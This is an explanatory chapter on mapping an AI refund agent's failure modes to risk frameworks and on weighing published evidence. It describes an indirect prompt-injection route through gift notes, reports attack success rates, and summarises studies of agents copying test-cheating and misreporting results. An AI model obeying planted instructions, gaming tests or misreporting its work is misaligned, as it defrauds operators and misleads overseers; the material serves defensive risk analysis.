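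The framework also covers two decisions that FMEA leaves out, since FMEA takes the system's existence for granted. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead, and under Manage 2.1 it considers alternatives that don't use AI. For the retailer, a few lines of ordinary software could approve the simplest claims, such as an unworn coat returned within ten days, with no risk of inventing a refund policy.

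### The characteristics and the twelve risks

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. These apply to a whole system, so they are too broad to be register entries, but they are useful for sorting requirements. If none of the retailer's requirements concerned privacy, for example, it would be worth checking whether one had been missed.

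A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks that such systems create or make worse:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
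| Confabulation | False content that the system states with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to self-harm or break the law |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Harm from the computing power that models use |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform |
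| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on the system, unjustified distrust of it, or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material and intimate images without consent |
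| Value chain and component integration | Third-party parts that nobody can trace or has properly vetted |

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks. NIST included only risks with empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from future systems. Most companies then used generative AI to produce text and pictures, so most of the twelve risks concern content. An agent that makes payments can do harm without producing any bad content, and the list is of little help with that kind of failure.

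### A crosswalk for the six failure modes

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one list with those of another. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) matches a set of company controls with all 72 subcategories and marks each match as direct or partial. The retailer can use the same labels if it adds "none". F6 needs two rows because its two mechanisms map differently.

| No. | Failure mode | Generative AI risk | Fit | Most relevant subcategories |
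|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Invents a refund policy | Confabulation | Direct | Measure 2.5 |
| F2 | Refunds the wrong order | Confabulation | Partial | Map 2.2, Measure 2.5 |
| F3 | Obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message | Information security, data privacy | Direct | Measure 2.7, 2.10 |
| F4 | Pays twice after a timeout | | None | Map 4.2, Measure 2.4 |
| F5 | Refuses valid claims more often in second-language English | Harmful bias | Direct | Measure 2.11, 3.3 |
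| F6a | Reports an unpaid refund because software cut an error message short | | None | Map 4.2, Measure 2.4 |
| F6b | Reports an unpaid refund despite a clear error message | Confabulation | Direct | Measure 2.4, 2.5 |

F1 is the easiest failure mode to map. The agent confidently states a 60-day rule for members of a loyalty scheme that doesn't exist, which is clearly confabulation. NIST adds that the danger comes when people believe the false content and act on it, which is the effect the register already records for F1.

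**F3** belongs under information security, where the profile includes prompt injection. Prompt injection means feeding a model text that makes it behave in ways its operator did not intend. NIST distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker enters the text into the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker has no direct access and plants the text in data the system is likely to retrieve. F3, as the register describes it, is direct because the customer writes to the agent, even though the instruction is hidden far below the signature.

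The distinction is useful because it prompts the team to consider how an indirect version could happen here. Suppose the retailer lets customers add a gift note to an order and stores the note in the order record. A customer could buy a $15 scarf, write an instruction to the agent in the gift note, and weeks later send an innocent message about a refund. The order lookup would then deliver the instruction to the agent, bypassing any filter on incoming messages. The team adds this as a second mechanism, F3b, and relabels the original F3a.

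**F5** fits the profile's harmful bias category, which explicitly includes differences in performance between groups or languages. NIST notes that people may disagree about the right baseline for judging harm when the problem is a gap between groups, so it prefers examples in which someone is worse off than with no AI system at all. In the earlier illustration, the agent refused 4% of valid claims in second-language English and 1% of the rest. Suppose the retailer's staff used to refuse 5% and 4%. The agent then refuses valid claims less often for both groups, but claims in second-language English have gone from being slightly more likely to be refused than the rest to being four times as likely. Neither group is worse off by the comparison NIST prefers, but the agent fails the retailer's own requirement that both groups have the same refusal rate. The category doesn't determine which baseline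 to use, so the retailer has to choose one and write it down.

**F2** only partly fits confabulation. If the order lookup doesn't return the right coat and the agent treats a similar one as the customer's, the mistake resembles confabulation. If the customer's message is ambiguous and the agent picks one of two real orders, the fault is that it didn't ask which one the customer meant, and it may not have generated anything false.

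**F6** shows why the mapping should follow the mechanism. The customer reads the same false sentence in F6a and F6b, but the causes differ. In F6b, the model contradicts a clear error message. The profile classifies output that diverges from the model's input as confabulation, so F6b fits that category. In F6a, the model draws a fairly natural conclusion from the shortened message. If the retailer filed F6a under confabulation, somebody would probably look for a more truthful model, which would not fix the software.

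### Whether F4 has a place

F4 is a plain software fault. Programmers were dealing with lost confirmations and repeated orders long before language models.

F4 has no natural place among the twelve risks, though two come close. Value chain and component integration covers third-party parts, and an outside company may well supply the payments tool. But the risk the profile describes is that users can't trace or vet those parts, and the retailer could know everything about its payments tool and still pay twice. Information security includes keeping a system available, but F4 involves no attacker and no security weakness. The list covers only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, which is a fair reason to leave F4 out, but an agent arguably does make this risk worse. A conventional program retries according to a fixed rule that an engineer can read, whereas the refund agent sent a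 second order in only some of the tests where the confirmation was blocked.

The four functions fit this failure better. Under Map 4.2, the retailer identifies the controls on each component, which should lead it to check whether the payments tool refuses repeated orders. Under Measure 2.4, it monitors the system and its components in production, which would include looking for duplicate payments. Measure 2.6 covers whether the system can fail safely. Govern 6.2 does not apply because it concerns failures in third-party data or AI systems, and a payments service is neither.

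These references are correct, but they would also fit almost any fault in almost any component. A team could follow Map 4.2 carefully and list "payments tool: $200 ceiling" as the control without thinking of a lost confirmation. The framework provides a place to record F4 once the team has found it, but the team needed STPA's scenario about missing feedback to find it.

### Why a risk category is not yet a failure mode

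The crosswalk's mapping is many-to-many. Confabulation covers three rows, and F3 falls under two risks. NIST's own mappings are also many-to-many. NIST links confabulation to four of the seven characteristics and human-AI configuration to six. It also suggests sorting the twelve risks into technical faults, misuse by people and effects on society, and it puts data privacy in all three groups.

Counting the register's references to each risk is therefore a poor way to judge its importance. Confabulation has three rows and harmful bias has one, but if the team split F5 into separate rows for zips, seams, buttons and linings, harmful bias would have four, even though the agent hadn't changed.

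A category also lacks the parts of a failure mode that make it possible to act on. Compare two entries:

| | Entry copied from the profile | Entry from the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Confabulation | The agent states a refund rule that the current policy does not contain |
| Function | | Reply |
| How to count it | | Compare each rule in a sample of replies with the policy |
| Possible safeguard | Monitor outputs | Hold back any reply that states a rule without a matching passage in the policy |

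The left-hand entry doesn't specify what the agent should have done, so nobody can count how often the failure occurred on a given day. The right-hand entry specifies a function and a requirement, so two people reading the same reply should usually agree on whether it failed. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, so a team that starts from a category still has to identify the event.

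### The revision, and a change of name

NIST's official *AI Risk Management Framework* web page states that version 1.0 is under revision, but no revised text had appeared by early December 2026. NIST reports that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The subcategories most likely to be affected are those under Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. It is less clear whether Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, will be affected, so the reference for F5 may change in the new version.

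The retailer should therefore record the version with each reference, as in "AI RMF 1.0, Measure 2.11". If NIST removes a subcategory, the failure mode mapped to it stays in the register. F5 is there because it breaches the retailer's own requirement and leaves customers without money they are owed, and both reasons hold regardless of NIST's wording.

NIST is preparing a second profile, for critical infrastructure such as power and water, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined in *Concept Note* on 7 April 2026. It will cover needs that the Generative AI Profile largely omits, including systems that behave predictably, degrade gracefully in bad conditions and fail safely. These are the properties that matter for F4, so this profile may eventually be a better reference for it, even though a clothing retailer is not critical infrastructure. On the project's web page, *Concept Note*, NIST invites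 operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work, but no draft had appeared by early December.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, and NIST is updating its communications to match. Elsewhere, the term usually means AI far beyond human ability, so a reader could easily mistake a federal document about ordinary chatbots for one about such systems. The change is also incomplete. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page since retitled with the new term, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Anyone looking for current US guidance should search for both terms.

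### Management standards and the EU AI Act

An organisation cannot be certified against the AI RMF, but an outside auditor can certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and records through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Its companion, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on applying the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI, and is closer in content to what the retailer's team has been doing.

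NIST has published a crosswalk between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Govern 1.3, on deciding how much risk management a system needs, corresponds to three clauses of the standard. Govern 1.5, on periodic review, also corresponds to three, including one on assessing an AI system's impact. The clause on planning risk treatment appears under both Govern 1.3 and Govern 1.4. A retailer that holds a certificate can use such a crosswalk to avoid writing the same document twice. But the certificate covers the management system, and the refund agent could still pay a refund twice even if that system meets every requirement.

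The EU AI Act is law, unlike the frameworks discussed above. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It also has to take account of data from the system in use, adopt measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level, and test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. A failure register is a sensible way to organise most of this work.

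Article 9 probably doesn't apply to the refund agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about jobs, education and credit, but not retail refunds. If it did apply, F5 might well count as a risk to fundamental rights, because it could amount to discrimination. But F4 costs the retailer money without threatening anyone's health, safety or rights, so a company that built its register only to satisfy Article 9 could leave F4 out.

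The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on the Act's list and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A company should take its date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because many guides still give the original one.

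### Lists of attacks

The AI RMF covers attacks only in general terms, but security organisations publish more detailed lists. OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintains a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models and a newer list for agents. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems, with case studies of real incidents and research demonstrations.

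OWASP's 2025 list for language models contains different kinds of entries, which affects how the team files them. Prompt injection is an attack and a possible mechanism for F3. Misinformation is something the system produces, and corresponds roughly to F1. Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs. This analysis calls that a hazard, and the retailer's payments tool is an example because it doesn't check whether an item qualifies. Putting all three in the failure mode column would mix a cause, a failure and a condition that makes failures worse.

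ATLAS is more useful for working out how an attack would proceed. For F3b, the attacker would first find out that the agent reads gift notes, perhaps by placing a cheap order and asking about it, then plant the instruction, then trigger it with a refund request. The retailer could intervene at each step. For example, it could stop the order lookup from returning gift notes, so that the planted instruction has no effect. The retailer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because the agent doesn't need gift notes to decide a refund.

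The most recent addition is a draft that NIST published on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments on until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a new index of these attacks so that readers can refer to individual entries.

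Considering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge helps in analyzing F3. The attacker wants a refund that the retailer doesn't owe. He can send messages and write gift notes but can't change the policy or the agent's instructions. He has read the public returns policy but doesn't know the wording of the instructions. Tests that assume the attacker knows the instructions will overstate how easily an ordinary customer could succeed, though they may be realistic for a former employee. The entries may still change after the comment period, so references to them should include the word "draft" and the date.

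### The bank examiners' framework

A bank supervisor has published the framework that deals most directly with agents like this one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the US. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business, which includes payments and customer service. The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars:

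| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity, compliance, privacy, data governance, model risk management, human controls (in the loop and on the loop) |
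| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability, human controls (in the loop and on the loop), performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What proves that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

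Two components appear twice, so this mapping is many-to-many as well. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. The retailer's staff are in the loop for refunds above $200. They are barely on the loop for smaller refunds, because they see only a sample of them the following day.

F4 fits easily here. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI adds to or changes risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A double payment is an operational failure whether a language model or a conventional program sent the second order, and the resilience pillar concerns whether the bank would notice, contain and correct it. This is an advantage over the twelve risks, which leave out failures that AI shares with other software.

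The most useful idea in the OCC's framework is that a bank may classify a use of AI by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives the system and how much human oversight remains, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. As the potential consequences grow, a bank might restrict the agent's autonomy, involve people more directly or have the system independently validated.

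Here are three systems that the retailer might run, with invented details:

| System | Consequence of a failure | What the system does alone | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model that drafts replies | A clumsy draft | Nothing reaches the customer | Staff edit every draft |
| Refund agent | Up to $200 per payment, across 10,000 cases a day | Decides and pays | Staff sample refunds the next day |
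| Fixed rule that refunds any parcel marked as lost | Up to $200 per payment | Pays | None |

By the OCC's criteria, the first of these needs the least attention. The third could be serious, because a courier's system that wrongly marked 1,000 parcels as lost would trigger up to $200,000 in payments before anybody checked. A retailer that ranked them by sophistication would put most of its effort into the first and ignore the third.

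The criteria also help the retailer recognise which changes call for a new classification. Raising the refund ceiling from $200 to $2,000 calls for one because each failure could be up to ten times as expensive, even though the model stays the same. Stopping the daily sample also calls for one, because mistakes would go on for longer. Switching to a better model changes none of the three criteria, but it may change how often the agent fails. Classification by consequence, agency and oversight shows where failure would matter most, but two agents in the same class can have very different failure rates, so somebody still has to measure them.

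The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks, let alone retailers. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, nevertheless lists what banks should be aware of when they use AI. That is sensible, since banks will want to know what their examiners have in mind. The framework is only a month old, so it is too early to tell whether it changes what examiners find.

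### Does mapping reduce harm?

Mapping can become a box-ticking exercise, in which a team spends weeks filling in framework references while the agent continues to make duplicate payments.

The AI RMF is worded so that an organisation that wanted to look diligent could satisfy a large part of it with documents alone. About half of its 72 subcategories call for documentation, including 15 of the 18 under Map. Far fewer require a result. One that does is Measure 2.6, under which the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance.

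Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), another law firm's note, suggested that companies that adopt the profile's practices may be able to rely on them as a defence against claims of negligence or bias. If that is right, documenting those practices is useful to a company even if it doesn't prevent any failures.

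Mapping has also become easy. Saxton drafted the crosswalk of all 72 items with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day. It matches every item to a control, 47 directly and 25 partially. This is a reasonable way to compare two frameworks, and the confidence rating for each match makes the crosswalk more transparent than most. But a complete set of references no longer shows that anybody has studied a particular system, since a retailer could generate one for the refund agent in an afternoon.

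A shared vocabulary is useful even if nobody is perfectly diligent. Sheh and Stanley want the infrastructure profile to settle differences in terminology between fields and to help operators pass their requirements on to developers and suppliers. The retailer's model supplier, for example, has never heard of F6b but will understand a question about confabulation. A common vocabulary also helps inside a company. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on expressing technology risks in comparable terms, so that executives can weigh them against each other and against other business risks. A director choosing between repairs to the refund agent and a new fire alarm needs to make that kind of comparison.

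Mapping can also expose gaps, provided the team reads the framework in the other direction. Instead of finding a subcategory for each row of the register, it takes each subcategory and asks what the retailer could show for it. Here is what that might turn up, again with invented findings:

| Subcategory | What the retailer finds | New owner |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.2: plans for third-party failures | No plan for an evening when the supplier's model is unavailable | Head of operations |
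| Measure 3.3: ways for users to report problems and appeal | A customer whose claim is refused can only write to the same agent again | Customer service manager |
| Manage 2.4: means of switching the system off | Two engineers can do it, and both work office hours | Head of engineering |
| Manage 3.2: monitoring of pre-trained models | Nobody repeats the tests when the supplier changes the model | Lead engineer for the agent |

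The team found none of these gaps while working on F1 to F6, because FMEA and STPA concentrated on how the agent handles a case. They are gaps in management, and a management framework is the right tool for finding them. Each now has a person responsible for closing it. But the team should not invent a row for every subcategory. NIST lets organisations choose, and a short note that Measure 2.12 is outside the analysis is better than a page of filler about energy use.

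There is a fair amount of evidence about how the frameworks were built but very little about what they achieve. NIST consulted widely on the AI RMF, through a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The 2023 framework left evaluation of its effectiveness to future work. No published study seems to compare failures or harm in organisations that use it with those in similar organisations that don't. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because companies that are already careful are more likely to adopt a framework.

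Two recent documents suggest that the existing guidance falls short in practice. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks, nearly four years after the AI RMF appeared. Sheh and Stanley ask operators to report confusion, contradictions and gaps in practical guidance, which implies that they expect some. Neither document is strong evidence against the framework, since matters might be worse without it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the incident response guidance as future work.

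The objection is therefore right that nobody can currently tell the retailer that mapping its register to the AI RMF will reduce wrong refunds by any particular amount. Mapping can reveal missing duties, as the reply points out, but this helps customers only if someone then takes on those duties.

The retailer can collect some evidence of its own by noting whether each reference led to a new row, owner or test, or to a different safeguard. So far, the references have led to one new mechanism (F3b) and four owners. References that changed nothing can stay in the register for the auditor, but they don't justify another week of mapping.

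It can also measure how much closing a gap helps. In the earlier illustration, the agent refuses 90 valid claims a day. Suppose the retailer responds to Measure 3.3 by letting customers appeal to a person, a third of those 90 customers appeal, and staff decide every appeal correctly. Thirty people a day then get money they are owed. But the retailer would need to check who appeals. If customers who write in English as a second language are less likely to appeal, the appeals will reduce the number of wrong refusals but widen the disparity that F5 describes.

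## Judging the published evidence for a failure mode

An accurate published failure rate can still be useless to the retailer, because it describes a different system doing a different job. Before filling in the register's evidence column, the team has to work out what each source establishes and how much of that applies to the refund agent.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The register entry "agents obey hidden instructions" could mean that the failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, that it has a particular mechanism, or that it causes a particular harm. A source can settle one of these claims without settling the others.

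| Kind of source | Can it happen? | Rate | Mechanism | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Yes, if the report is reliable | No | Sometimes a clue | Yes, in that one case |
| Field data, such as the agent's own traces | Yes | Yes, for that system and period | Associations only | Only if somebody follows up the customers |
| Controlled experiment | Yes | Only under the test conditions | The best evidence | Rarely, since most are simulations |
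| Benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) | Yes | Only on its own tasks | No | No |
| Expert argument | Makes it plausible | No | Suggests one to test | Suggests one to look for |

One good example is enough to show that a failure can happen. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested agents on business tasks. GPT-6 Luna on a low setting ended 1,052 runs in a wrong final state without written guides and 930 when it could consult them. So a recent model can finish a task and leave the records wrong. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of runs, and that rate would apply only to this benchmark.

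A rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying a measured failure probability by the number of queries, then repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The broadest definition includes gibberish. For F1, the retailer could count every invented rule or only those that a customer might act on, and one rate could be several times the other.

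Surveys and expert arguments are more useful for deciding where to look. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) lists infinite loops, prompt injection and "hallucination in action" among the open challenges for agents. This is a good reason to test for all of them, but not evidence of how they arise in a given system.

The claim that a failure caused harm is often the hardest to support, because the harm may have another cause. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives an example from drug safety. Insulin can look as if it causes heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk is already higher. Similarly, if the retailer sent only disputed claims to the agent, the agent's customers would complain more than those served by staff, even if the agent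 decided every claim correctly. Hammad and colleagues also warn that closer monitoring of one group turns up more problems in that group. A retailer that reviews its agent more closely than its staff will find more of the agent's mistakes.

### Whether a result transfers

Ziosi and colleagues point out that what an AI system can do depends on its context, its prompts and the tools and other systems around it. A finding about "Claude" or "GPT" is therefore a finding about one whole configuration. Six questions help the team compare that configuration with its own:

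- **Model and version:** Is it the same version, with the same settings?
- **Instructions and tools:** What did the agent know about the rules, and what could it do?
- **Task:** Did the work resemble refund claims?
- **Users:** Were they ordinary customers, researchers or attackers?
- **Safeguards:** Which checks were in place?
- **Date:** When did the researchers run the test, as opposed to publishing it?

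Changing only a model's tools can reverse a test result. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The refund agent does neither of these jobs, so none of these figures can be used as its attack success rate.

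A mismatch between the tested system and the deployed one weakens some claims more than others. The screen result is still decent evidence that a capable model can obey a planted instruction, even though the retailer's agent never sees a screen. But almost any mismatch makes a published rate unreliable as an estimate for the deployed system.

### Citing a result on a superseded model

The rate is also the first thing to go out of date. The agency Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that the rate of dishonest summaries of code fell from 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% with the new release. If the retailer had entered 65% as the rate for "Claude" under F6b, a related failure in which the model misreports a clear error, the figure could have been 14 times too high after one upgrade. The team should also check the figures against the system card,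 because the agency's summary is second-hand.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, show the same problem in a single experiment. They trained an agent that cheated on coding tests, gave its work to other models as reference material, and counted how often those models cheated too. A good citation of their result would read:

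In September 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of submissions after receiving ten pieces of a cheating agent's code, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5. Nobody has run this test on the retailer's model.

The entry is in the past tense and includes the version, the date and the conditions. It also includes the newer result so that nobody takes the older one as current. A summary such as "AI agents copy cheating 85% of the time" would omit these details. The old result is still useful as evidence that copying can happen and as a reason to repeat the test.

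### Vaid's experiments on cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered each one, fixing the design and analysis before seeing any results. In the best-known finding, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

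The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted a set number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat made a large difference for all three models. gpt-5.6-luna also cheated more than the much older gpt-4.1, so the retailer can't assume that an upgrade makes a failure rarer.

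The first column shows why none of these figures works as a general rate. In other experiments, the same gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time alone and 33% of the time in the first round of a new team, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this gap to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and without that sentence.

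The evidence on mechanism is good but incomplete. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the record shows them a method that passes, and the results fit a mixture of both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label clearly matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

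Suppose the retailer plans to replace its single agent with several that can look up how the others decided similar claims. The six questions give this comparison:

| Question | Vaid's experiments | The retailer's planned team |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | gpt-5.6-luna for about 80% of agents, five other commercial models for the rest | The supplier's current model, which is not among the six |
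| Instructions and tools | A ban on cheating, and a shared record with labels | The refund policy, and a shared record of approved and declined claims |
| Task | Code that no honest agent could get past the tests | Claims that mostly have a right answer under the policy |
| Users | None | Customers, some of them dishonest |
| Safeguards | Automatic labels, with a reviewer or warnings in some experiments | The $200 ceiling and the next-day sample |
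| Date | November 2026 | The following year |

The experiments support a warning that one wrongly approved refund in the shared record could lead other agents to approve similar claims, and that a later correction might not fully undo the effect. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The equivalent here is to keep a refund out of the shared record until somebody has checked it.

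Timing also matters for warnings. When the cheat had no label, only 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent sent a chat message about the faulty test. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same message.

The experiments don't support a forecast that 94% of the retailer's agents will copy a wrong refund. Every task put honesty and success in direct conflict, which few refund claims do. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so those experiments can't show how often one would arise in normal work. None of the experiments measured harm. Results varied even among programming problems. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

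Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, whereas all the OpenAI models copied. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying often and GPT-5.5 less than 1% of the time. The two studies tested different model versions and different kinds of cheating, so both can be right, but neither is a sound basis for choosing a supplier. Hu and colleagues add that a model may fail to copy because it can't carry out the trick, so not copying doesn't show that a model is honest.

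The retailer could run a small version of the experiment itself by having its agents decide the same 200 past claims twice, once with a record of correct decisions and once with a single wrong approval added to that record.

### Benchmarks that mislead their users

Suppliers usually support claims about their models with benchmark scores, but benchmarks can fail too. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, which applies failure mode analysis to benchmarks. A failure mode here is a way a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real decision. The researchers read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes and 196 measures against them.

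BenchRisk assigns each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Its risk is severity times likelihood. Each measure that a benchmark has adopted reduces one or both, and the benchmark gains points equal to the drop in risk. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can tune a model to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gains 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of language understanding, has no such restriction and gains no points.

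The points add up to a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question for the user | AILuminate | WinoGrande | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Will the result stay valid? | 75 | 4 | 0 |
| Correctness | Is it free of bias? | 77 | 68 | 66 |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it cover what it claims to cover? | 51 | 33 | 51 |
| Consistency | Would a repeat give the same result? | 81 | 86 | 81 |
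| Intelligibility | Will the user understand it? | 86 | 65 | 47 |

McGregor and colleagues found significant risk on at least one dimension in all 26 benchmarks. Longevity was the worst dimension, with 24 benchmarks scoring 28 or less. They attribute this mainly to academic norms, since researchers publish their test questions so that others can repeat the work, and developers can then train on them. Sixteen benchmarks also had no safeguard against the task being too broad for any set of questions to cover.

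BenchRisk's scores depend on judgement. When five of the researchers separately rated BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, a kappa of 0.53. Some of them had also helped create AILuminate, which ranked first. Benchmarks may have protections that their public documents don't mention, and there is little evidence yet that a high score prevents bad decisions. BenchRisk is therefore more useful to the retailer as a list of questions than as a ranking. If the supplier cites a benchmark, the team can ask whether the model's developers had access to the benchmark's questions. The team should also keep its own test claims private.

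### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the retailer tests the refund agent 300 times and sees no failures. To find out what that proves, let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

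Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

If an agent has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 1%, so an agent that handles 10,000 cases a day could still get 100 of them wrong.

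| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures a day that it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few tests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the same calculation to argue against trusting an agent after ten clean runs, since those runs could come from an agent that never fails or from one that fails a quarter of the time.

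The bound means that the tests can't rule out 100 failures a day, though the true figure could be zero. The number of tests worth running depends on the decision, since comparing two versions of a model takes far more than checking one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 tests of each version.

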